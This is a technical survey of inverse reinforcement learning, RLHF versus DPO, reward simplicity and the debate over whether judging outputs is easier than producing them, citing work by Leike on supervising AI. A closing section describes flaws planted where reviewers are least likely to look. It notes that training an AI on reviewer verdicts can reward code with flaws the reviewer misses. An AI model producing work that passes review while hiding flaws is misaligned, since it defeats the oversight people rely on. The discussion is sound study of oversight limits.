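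The learner needs more varied demonstrations for its reward to carry over to very different environments. One drive with the bridge closed would rule out the shaped reward in the example above, because the driver would take the ring road. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same expert in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which does not change the best policy.

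That result assumes perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. With a finite set of recordings, environments that technically differ enough may still be too similar to recover a reward that carries over. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the agent is rewarded for being in the second. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and almost none in the other. The environments pass the older test for being different enough, but the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly. An agent trained on that reversed reward performs very badly in a third environment where actions do matter.

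They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. If the recovered reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, its regret in any environment is at most

ε̂ / [ c · sin²(θ₂/2) ],

where θ₂ is a measure of how different the two training environments are and c depends on the problem. At 90 degrees, sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is about 0.0076, so the same error in fitting the experts allows about 66 times as much regret.

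The constant c can be tiny, and the bound gets worse as the expert becomes less random. For example, a driver who always takes the bridge shows little about how much worse the ring road is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid with wind blowing north for one expert and east for the other. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward worked better when the wind came from a new direction. The problem was very small, but they used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert.

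### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, it makes sense to choose carefully which environments to collect them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm for this. The expert first demonstrates the task in each available environment, and the learner fits a reward to all the demonstrations so far. For each environment, the learner then calculates how much the expert's behavior would change if the parts of the reward that are still uncertain changed. The expert gives the next demonstration in the environment where behavior would change most, and the learner refits the reward and repeats the process.

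In the bridge example, moving reward from the last leg to the first turn changes nothing while the bridge is open but a lot when it is closed. If the learner is uncertain which of the two places the reward belongs in, it requests a demonstration with the bridge closed.

After the warm-up, and ignoring logarithms, the worst regret across the available environments is at most of order d⋆d/N. Here N is the number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions in which the reward can be learned from these environments, and d⋆ measures how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner kept cycling through the environments, their number would replace d in the comparable bound, so with 100 environments and 10 directions the bound would be ten times as high. In an environment outside the set, any part of the reward that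 can't be learned from the training environments adds error that more demonstrations don't reduce. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is.

One experiment used sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that choosing mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up, which is the one the guarantee covers, needed about 60 to catch up. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

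This approach requires environments that are easy to change. Researchers can vary the weight of an object in a robotics lab or close a bridge in a driving simulator, but a city is unlikely to close a real bridge to collect training data.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Different demonstrators can also narrow down the reward, even if none of them is an expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator an upper limit on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward. The algorithm keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can make the best policy optimal, or nearly so, even if no demonstrator comes close to it, provided that the demonstrators'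 strengths together cover enough of the task.

One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the recovered reward, the truly best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy inverse RL, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as preferences.

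A constant reward would get a perfect score on this measure, since every policy is optimal for it, and it also satisfies all the limits. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. In their second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned from them to score answers. It scored the correct answer above one with a small error in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A constant score would get only 50% on this test, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

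Behavior alone can't supply the limits on the demonstrators' shortfall, so someone has to know roughly how good each demonstrator is. This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Both tests show less ambiguity about the reward, but the environment stayed the same in both.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Sometimes a learner has to act in a new environment without further demonstrations and without knowing which reward is right. It could pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, which is optimistic, or guard against the worst one, which can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the policy with the lowest average regret over a large set of rewards that fit. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so this is the same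 as planning with the average of those rewards.

The average depends on which rewards are in the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1 favors some expert policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They define a set without this bias. If the expert always takes the best action, the average reward over this set is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. If the expert has an entropy bonus, the average is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

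The first formula is the reward in the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, where the person wants to do whatever they do. Averaging cancels the differences between possible goals and leaves a reward for repeating the expert's actions. In simulations on a grid where the direction controls had been reversed, the resulting policy was close to one designed to match the expert's visits and actions as closely as possible. In the bridge example, the formula would reward the driver for turning toward the closed bridge.

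### When a copied policy transfers as well

If a recovered reward mostly repeats what the expert did, copying the expert directly may work just as well. Copying should also be competitive when the dynamics don't change. For example, when a language model writes an answer, each new token is added to the text in the same way for every prompt. Shaping in the recovered reward is therefore harmless, and success on unfamiliar prompts depends on how well the learned policy or reward generalizes. This no longer holds if the model uses tools or talks to people who respond differently from those in training.

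*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* directly compares methods under changed dynamics. The researchers generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed similarly. In other sets, the environments differed either evenly or unevenly. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

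| Method | Training environments | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inverse RL, no warm-up | Chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inverse RL, taking turns | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, which learns one policy for varied dynamics | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavior cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse RL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

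With demonstrations from a single environment, cloning transferred better than either method that learned a reward, probably because planning in a new environment can exploit arbitrary shaping in the recovered reward, while a clone repeats actions that were sensible before. In the uneven sets, cloning from one environment did almost as well as inverse RL that cycled through all ten environments.

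Inverse RL did much better when it could choose among the environments, but the reward doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the even sets, RIME learned a single policy without a reward it could reuse for planning, and its regret was about a quarter of the regret of inverse RL from one environment. Much of the improvement there seems to come from seeing the expert under varied conditions. In the uneven sets, RIME did no better than inverse RL from one environment, and only active selection clearly beat cloning.

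## Whether a reward is simpler to learn than the policy it produces

A copied policy can transfer about as well as a recovered reward, so the case for learning rewards depends more heavily on Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is a more "succinct" description of the task than the policy. A shorter description generally takes less data to learn, but whether the reward or the policy is shorter depends on the task and on what the learner already knows.

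### A maze and a corridor

Suppose an agent has to reach one square of a 10-by-10 maze as quickly as possible. Specifying the goal square takes about 7 bits, since log₂ 100 is 6.6. A table of moves takes 2 bits per square to pick one of four directions, or about 200 bits. That is an upper limit, because in a maze without walls a short rule, "go to the goal's column, then to its row", can replace the table. A maze with winding walls may have no such short rule.

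The amount of data needed differs by a similar factor. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 10⁶⁰, but only 100 goals. This makes log|Π| about 139 for a learner that chooses among tables and 4.6 for one that chooses among goals. The bound for behavior cloning grows in proportion to log|Π|, so the first learner may need 30 times as many demonstrations. If the demonstrator stops at the goal, one run reveals it. As in Abbeel and Ng's grid, though, the learner that chooses among goals also needs a map or practice to turn the goal into moves.

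In another example, an agent moves through a corridor of 100 rooms. In each room it can go right, which earns between 1 and 128 points depending on the room, or leave by a side door, which ends the run. Going right is always best, so the policy is a single rule. The reward is a table of 100 point values at 7 bits each, or 700 bits.

If the learner has a map and unlimited computing power, neither the reward nor the policy can be much shorter than the other. "Do whatever is best under this reward" describes a policy in little more space than the reward takes. Similarly, a policy can be turned into a reward of about the same length by giving 1 point for each action the policy takes, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. In the corridor, that means 1 point for going right, which produces the same behavior as the 700-bit table. The "succinct" claim therefore has to be about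 the form in which a learner searches. A network trained to predict moves searches over tables of moves, even when a 7-bit description of the best table exists.

Whether the reward is simpler to learn also depends on the kind of data. A learner can't infer the payments from demonstrations in the corridor, so it can fit them with the short reward. People who judge walks through different rooms will favor walks through the better-paid rooms, and a reward model fitted to their choices has to learn payments that don't affect the best policy.

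### Training on judgments without a reward model

Language models allow a direct comparison, because developers can train them on the same judgments with or without a reward model. The second step of RLHF, after fitting a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, is to find the policy with the highest value of

average r(x, y) − α · KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The number α sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

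π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = α log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + α log Z(x).

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. If the person preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

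−log σ( α log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − α log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the same choice formula that reward models use. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer, halves that of the other, and α is 1. The implied rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, and σ(1.39) = 0.8, so the policy in effect predicts that people pick the first answer 80% of the time.

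*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as two views of the same problem. DPO is simpler to run. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO keeps only the policy's parameters in memory and doesn't have to generate answers during training.

It is therefore puzzling that RLHF often gives better results. The reward model is computed from the recorded judgments, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those judgments do. When the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them without any new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, using a reward model can lose information but can't add any.

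### The equivalence theorem

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of reward model. A global reward model scores a finished answer. A local one is built from a policy, and its score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. The paper proves that, with no reference policy and an added entropy bonus, RLHF and direct training produce the same policy if the set of candidate rewards is exactly the set of local rewards.

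Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set, so they find the same reward, which is the log-probability of some policy π. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize reward plus entropy, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). That policy is π, so the reinforcement learning step returns the policy that direct training already found. The result holds for any number of judgments, even if they cover few kinds of answer. It resembles Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence for demonstrations.

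With a reference policy, RLHF matches DPO if we further assume that the model can represent the best policies exactly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when a condition behind the equivalence fails, the policy that RLHF converges to doesn't minimize DPO's loss, so the two methods learn different policies.

### The same optimizer with different data

Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods in an experiment that nearly met the theorem's assumptions. They trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts in at most 53 tokens, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and was trained on the same comparisons.

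They also used DPO as the optimizer for both the offline and online versions, so only the training data differed. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest and lowest as if a person had compared them.

When online training started from the fine-tuned model, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, as judged by GPT-4o. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without using any new human judgments. A second pass over the human comparisons didn't close the gap.

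Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that the extra summaries add no information but make the search easier, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even if the original ones determine the solution. In that case, more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the training set by adding posts barely changed the win rate. Another was that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To check this, they trained everything on summaries from a single policy, with GPT-4o as the judge, and online training still improved on the offline policy.

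An explanation based on coverage is harder to rule out. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* attributes DPO's weakness partly to policies drifting toward answers that the recorded comparisons don't cover, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores what the policy writes. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it fully explains the gap, because the gap remained when both of their versions used the same penalty for moving away from the reference.

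They also found that global reward models predicted held-out human choices better than local ones, and that local ones did better than DPO's implied rewards, which include the reference policy. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers used each one to pick the best of many new summaries. This ranking is consistent with RLHF's advantage, but it leaves open why models with the same starting point and data differ.

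### A shortcut through policy space

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a version of the "succinct" claim. They suppose that for tasks like summarization, a good reward is simpler than the policy that is best for it, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward model then finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it. In effect, RLHF searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In the maze, that means searching 100 tables of moves instead of 10⁶⁰.

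The hypothesis assumes that training favors simple functions among those the network can represent. The usual argument, that there are fewer rewards than policies, doesn't apply here because the reward model and the policy were nearly the same network and so had about the same number of candidate functions. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training would favor simple functions, such as a tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with small weights, but they don't agree on one.

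If every policy implies a reward, it may seem odd that one could be harder to learn than the other. The difficulty is that a policy writes one token at a time. To choose a token well, it needs to know how good the finished answer is likely to be, which is the Q-function:

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(ξ) ), summed over every answer ξ that begins with the text s and the token a.

A global reward model only has to score a complete summary. A local one has to divide that score among the tokens, and each token's share depends on all the ways the summary could continue. A simple formula converts a Q-function into a policy, but converting a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO avoids that problem by learning the policy directly from preference judgments.

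Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

### Two tests that remove the gap

The hypothesis predicts that online training loses its advantage when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this by simplifying the policy in one experiment and complicating the reward in another.

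The first experiment used two-word summaries. A policy that writes only two words hardly has to plan ahead, so its Q-function is close to the reward. Online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

In the second experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To calculate this score, a model must know the reference summaries, and it could then copy them, so judging a summary is about as hard as writing one. Online training gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

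These figures aren't directly comparable with the gap of 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues measured between offline DPO and online training, because that online training started from the fine-tuned model. In both tests here, it started from the offline DPO policy. The fair comparison is with the results on ordinary summaries when online training also started from the offline DPO policy, and there it did help.

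The two-word test changes the difficulty of planning, but it also leaves less room for improvement. The use of GPT-4o to judge the two-word summaries is less likely to explain the result, because online training still helped when GPT-4o judged summaries of ordinary length.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited judgments, because the data would then determine the best policy without help from a reward. This prediction remains untested. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their comparisons, the gap stayed about the same. They infer that even the full set is far too small to determine the policy. This is compatible with the hypothesis, but the gap would also stay constant if it didn't depend on the amount of data.

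### When one of the models is too weak

The equivalence theorem assumes that both models can represent what they need to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when they can't. It first assumes unlimited judgments and perfect optimization for both methods, so that any difference between them comes from the limits of the models.

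| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy model is too weak | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

One of their examples covers both unequal cases. It has three possible answers, two equally good and one bad, and the model represents the bad answer as exactly halfway between the good ones. The log-probability of the bad answer is then always the average of the other two, so the policy can make the bad answer unlikely only by strongly favoring one good answer over the other.

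Suppose a good answer earns 12 points, α is 1, and the log-probabilities of the two good answers can differ by at most 4. RLHF has access to the reward, so it uses the full difference of 4, giving the good answers probabilities of 86.7% and 1.6% and the bad answer 11.7%. DPO fits the policy to people's judgments, and people who compare the two good answers choose each one half the time. It therefore makes them equally likely, which forces the bad answer to be equally likely too, at 33%. Online DPO produces the same policy as DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make it behave more like RLHF.

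If the reward model has this limitation instead, the result reverses. The best reward it can fit is the same for all three answers, so RLHF doesn't change the policy. DPO can represent the right probabilities and learns them.

When both models are too weak but the candidate rewards are exactly those the policies imply, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well. Online DPO can then beat both if it gets true judgments of the answers its current policy produces.

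It isn't obvious which case applies in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak model because it has to capture the Q-function, and they cite a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Swamy and colleagues, however, say it is common practice to use a reward model at least as complex as the policy.

Shi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using another model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when it could use this reward directly and the researchers froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but froze most of the reward model. Freezing layers is a crude way to weaken a model, but the results show that which method does better depends on whether the policy or the reward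 model is weak.

### A reward that depends on few features

Shi and colleagues also constructed a case where both models are strong enough and RLHF still needs less data. The policy writes two words. Each word has d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first word. The part of the reward that depends on the second word is simple and is given to the reward learner in advance.

A reward model can exploit the fact that most of its weights are zero. DPO can't, because its score for the first word also has to include the value of the second words that could follow. That value depends on the reference policy and mixes many features together, so nearly all of the d weights matter. With n judgments, the errors are of order

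(k log d) / n for the reward model, and d / n for DPO.

The error here is the average squared mistake in predicting the reward difference between the two answers in a recorded pair. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, k log d is 10 × 9.21 = 92.1, so DPO's error is 10,000/92.1, or about 109, times as large, ignoring constants.

This ratio comes with a serious limitation. The smaller error requires an estimator that finds the best set of ten features, and there are about 3 × 10³³ sets to choose from. For a method that runs in reasonable time, Shi and colleagues only prove an error of order √(k log d / n). They also prove that DPO can't do better than d/n only when n is at least of order d², which is 100 million judgments in this example. At that point the figures, again without constants, are:

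| Method | Order of the error with 100 million judgments |
|---|---|
| Reward model, best set of ten features | 0.0000009 |
| DPO | 0.0001 |
| Reward model, efficient method | 0.001 |

The guarantee for the efficient reward learner is about ten times worse than the one for DPO. It becomes better than DPO's below roughly a million judgments, but the theorem doesn't rule out that DPO does better than its own guarantee in that range. The efficient method may also do better than its guarantee. The proof therefore establishes a statistical difference but doesn't show that a practical algorithm can benefit from it.

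The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With d = 10,000, that is 420 to 750 features instead of ten, and the ratio falls from 109 to between 1.4 and 2.6. Constants could easily outweigh a difference that small.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) build on this theory in *DDO-RM*, but they say the theory's strongest results rest on stylized constructions. They take from it only the weaker claim that a reward can sometimes be statistically simpler than the policy it produces.

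The experiments offer some support for the practical claim. With 1,000 to 9,000 judgments about the safety or quality of answers, GPT-2 Large predicted preferences better as an ordinary reward model than through DPO's implied reward. The ordinary reward model's advantage appeared as the number of judgments fell.

### Checking a route without being able to find one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. If policies are bad at evaluating outputs because they also have to learn to generate them, a policy trained with DPO should be bad at recognizing these routes.

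In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to produce them. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of routes through networks, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, its implied reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs did so 98.0% of the time. But when the first model was used to write routes, none were correct, even for the networks it had trained on.

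Their theorem explains how this is possible. The implied reward depends on how much more probable an answer has become relative to the reference policy, not on its absolute probability. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, a policy only needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/α). With δ = 3 and α = 1, this factor is about 20. If the reference policy writes a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the implied reward of a policy that does so once in 50 billion attempts can rank every correct route above every incorrect one.

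This refutes one part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They used the difference in difficulty between generating and judging to explain both why RLHF produced better policies and why ordinary reward models predicted held-out choices better than policies did. But a policy can judge well without generating well, so the difficulty of generating can't by itself explain why policies judge worse than reward models.

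RLHF may still produce better policies because it searches only those that are best for simple rewards. Razin and colleagues say that the gap between generating and judging may explain differences between the trained policies. In their experiment, the model learned an almost perfect reward but still had no useful policy. Reinforcement learning might not have fixed this, because a policy that never writes a correct route never receives the reward for one.

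The theorem also does not show how many judgments a policy needs to become a good judge, the question Shi and colleagues' example addresses. Razin and colleagues criticize that example on other grounds, saying it uses unusual models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues propose a different reason why policies are worse at judging answers. They suggest that a policy's implied reward depends too much on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training the model to score one higher tends to raise the scores of the others. A policy's implied reward is instead built from the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with one another, so making "Yes" more likely at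 the start of an answer can make "Sure" less likely.

In a controlled test, researchers trained ordinary reward models and policies with implied rewards to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four phrasings of each. Both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models still scored 100%, but the implied rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implied rewards almost always favored the wrong answer when the wording changed.

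The effect was smaller but still present in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the percentages of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
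| Math | Similar math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implied rewards did worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they were 10 points better at judging math and code. If the only difference were that a policy is harder to learn, we would not expect this reversal. Razin and colleagues don't explain it, and they expect other factors also matter.

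They suggest that reliance on wording could also explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF. Swamy and colleagues' test with ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish this explanation from their own, because ROUGE-L rewards matching words, so a model that relies on wording would have no disadvantage there.

A test on longer tasks might distinguish the two explanations. Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of learning a reward will grow on problems that need more planning, such as long conversations or the work of AI agents, because the policy becomes more complex while the reward may stay simple. If the advantage comes from sensitivity to wording instead, there is no obvious reason to expect it to grow.

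## Tasks where judging a result is harder than producing one

In some tasks, producing a good result is easy but judging an arbitrary one is very hard. Someone who can demonstrate such a task may be a poor judge of another person's attempt. These tasks are exceptions to the belief that judging a result is easier than producing it, which resembles the narrower hypothesis that a reward is simpler to learn than a policy. When judging is easier, people can train AI systems on tasks they couldn't do themselves, because they only need to recognize good attempts.

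### Where the common view comes from

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Leike (2023) calls it "a really general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match even if they can't play well, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer even if they can't build one. Leike wants to train AI systems to do alignment research, which studies how to make AI do what people intend. The plan depends on such research being easier to evaluate than to produce.

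The classic example comes from computer science, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the kind of route in Razin and colleagues' experiment, is in NP because the route itself is the proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

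Critics of the view that judging a result is easier than producing one object that a problem only belongs to NP if its "yes" answers are easy to check. The belief that P ≠ NP therefore concerns only problems already selected for easy checking. Even for these problems, a "no" answer may be hard to check. One route proves that a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, but no known kind of short proof works for every network without one. Everyday examples may be selected in a similar way, since sports have rules that make the winner obvious and companies prefer to outsource work they can inspect.

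Leike acknowledges exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But other examples from cryptography favor the common view that judging a result is easier than producing one. For instance, anyone can verify a digital signature, though it is very hard to produce without the secret key.

### A program that halts

The critics' best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop running. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the problem for all programs.

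Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the prediction is "halts", and stops if the prediction is "doesn't halt". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

The comparison is a little unfair because the producer chooses one program, while the judge has to handle every program anyone could write. Some individual programs, such as one that prints "hello", are as easy to check as they are to write.

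Producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes can be easier than checking one. The producer picks two large primes and multiplies them, which takes a fraction of a second. A judge who sees only the product has to look for its factors, which is far slower when the number has hundreds of digits. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes.

### Sending unclear work back

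Defenders of the common view reply that a judge only has to assess what the producer submits, and can reject anything unclear and ask for another attempt. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. The buyer would struggle to measure it precisely enough, but can easily ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler program or for a proof.

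HTML, the code that web pages are written in, is hard to check for harmful code. Many websites therefore accept users' comments only in a simpler format that leaves little room for it.

Rejecting results that the judge finds hard to understand works only if some good results are easy to recognize. When the best results are hard to understand, the judge rejects them too. The strategy is most likely to fail when the judge doesn't notice that a result is unclear.

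Suppose a contractor delivers a long program to a company. The company's reviewer can't follow one function and asks for a simpler version, as the strategy recommends. But the reviewer will accept another function that looks clear, even if it contains a security flaw. An honest contractor might leave such a flaw by accident, but a dishonest one can put it where the reviewer, who has to check the whole program, is least likely to look. Training an AI system on the reviewer's verdicts can have a similar effect without any dishonesty, because training favors any code the reviewer accepts, including code with flaws the reviewer misses.

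Defenders answer that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Leike gives the example of a reviewer who uses a language model to find which line of code contains a bug and which input triggers it. If the reviewer still doubts that a security flaw is real, someone can demonstrate it by attacking the program. Checking a reported flaw is then easier than finding one, so the reviewer can delegate the search.

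However, the company wants to know that no serious flaws remain, and confirming individual flaws doesn't establish that. Suppose the program has ten flaws and a review finds each one independently with 90% probability. The chance that at least one flaw survives is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After two independent reviews, that chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But if someone designed a flaw to escape notice, reviewers who work in similar ways will probably all miss it, and further reviews help much less.

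It is hard to find out how common such cases are, because nobody notices the flaws that fool everyone. Defenders suggest looking at fields like software security, where a successful attack eventually settles the question, and at the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking programs. In the entries they looked at, a layperson could recognize the trick fairly quickly after someone explained it. This supports the claim that flaws are easy to confirm, but doesn't show that someone would have found them without the explanation.

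Comparisons between judging and producing also have to apply the same standard to both. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers can miss some errors without much consequence. If a single missed error ended a reviewer's career, hardly anyone would agree to review, but the same penalty for authors' errors would deter nearly everyone from writing papers too.

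### One right answer or many

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works out when the ability to produce answers is enough to judge them. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also judge a submission by comparing the two. But someone who can only judge may have to try every possible answer to find the correct one, which for a four-digit code means up to 10,000 attempts.

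The comparison step is usually easy, as when checking that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number, but it may take an expert to see that two proofs are equivalent.

With many correct answers, a submission can differ from the judge's own answer and still be right, so producing an answer no longer settles the matter. Meanwhile, producing gets easier. If a producer guesses at random and can check each guess, the average number of guesses needed is

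number of possible answers / number of correct answers.

With 10,000 possible codes, that is 10,000 guesses if one code is correct and only 2 if half of them are.

One of Chandak and colleagues' examples is the task of producing two networks with different structures, meaning that relabeling the points of one can't turn it into the other. A producer can draw one network with three connections and another with four. But a judge may receive two large networks that have the same number of points and connections and look alike in every obvious way, and it can be very hard to tell whether their structures differ.

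Besides the number of correct answers, it matters whether a simple rule separates them from wrong ones. Half of all whole numbers are odd, but a judge can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit. Without such a rule, judging becomes hard. A producer can avoid the difficult cases by giving a familiar kind of answer that is clearly right, but a judge has to deal with whatever someone submits.

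There are many safe ways to merge onto a freeway. A driver needs to know only one of them, but someone judging a self-driving car may have to decide whether accelerating into a small gap was skillful or reckless. This is a reason to prefer demonstrations for such tasks, although a demonstrator's habits show only a small part of what would be acceptable.

RLHF raters usually have an easier task than deciding whether an answer is right, because they only choose the better of two. Chandak and colleagues point out that someone who can verify single answers can also pick the correct one from a list. Someone who can pick from a list may not be able to verify single answers, because they can rely on one of the options being correct.

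Choosing can also depend on superficial clues. Chandak and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-4B to answer MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from the answer options alone. The model chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The wrong options evidently differed from the right ones in ways that had nothing to do with the question.

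### Which real tasks are hard to check

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorts tasks by how long it takes to check a solution compared with producing one:

| Checking compared with producing | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much quicker | Solving a sudoku; building a website like Instagram; finding an answer that requires browsing hundreds of web pages |
| About the same | Adding two 900-digit numbers; writing some data-processing programs |
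| Much slower | Writing an essay full of factual statements; proposing a new diet |

A task's place in the table depends on what counts as success. Wei is right that a layperson can quickly see whether the website works, but they can't see whether it protects users' passwords. By that standard, the website has the same problem as the contractor's code.

Wei's cases of slow checking also differ from the halting example, where the producer can easily write a program that is certain to be right. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this diet benefits the general population would take years. Proposing a diet that is known to be healthy would take at least as long. Likewise, an author who makes sure that every statement in an essay is true has to check the facts too.

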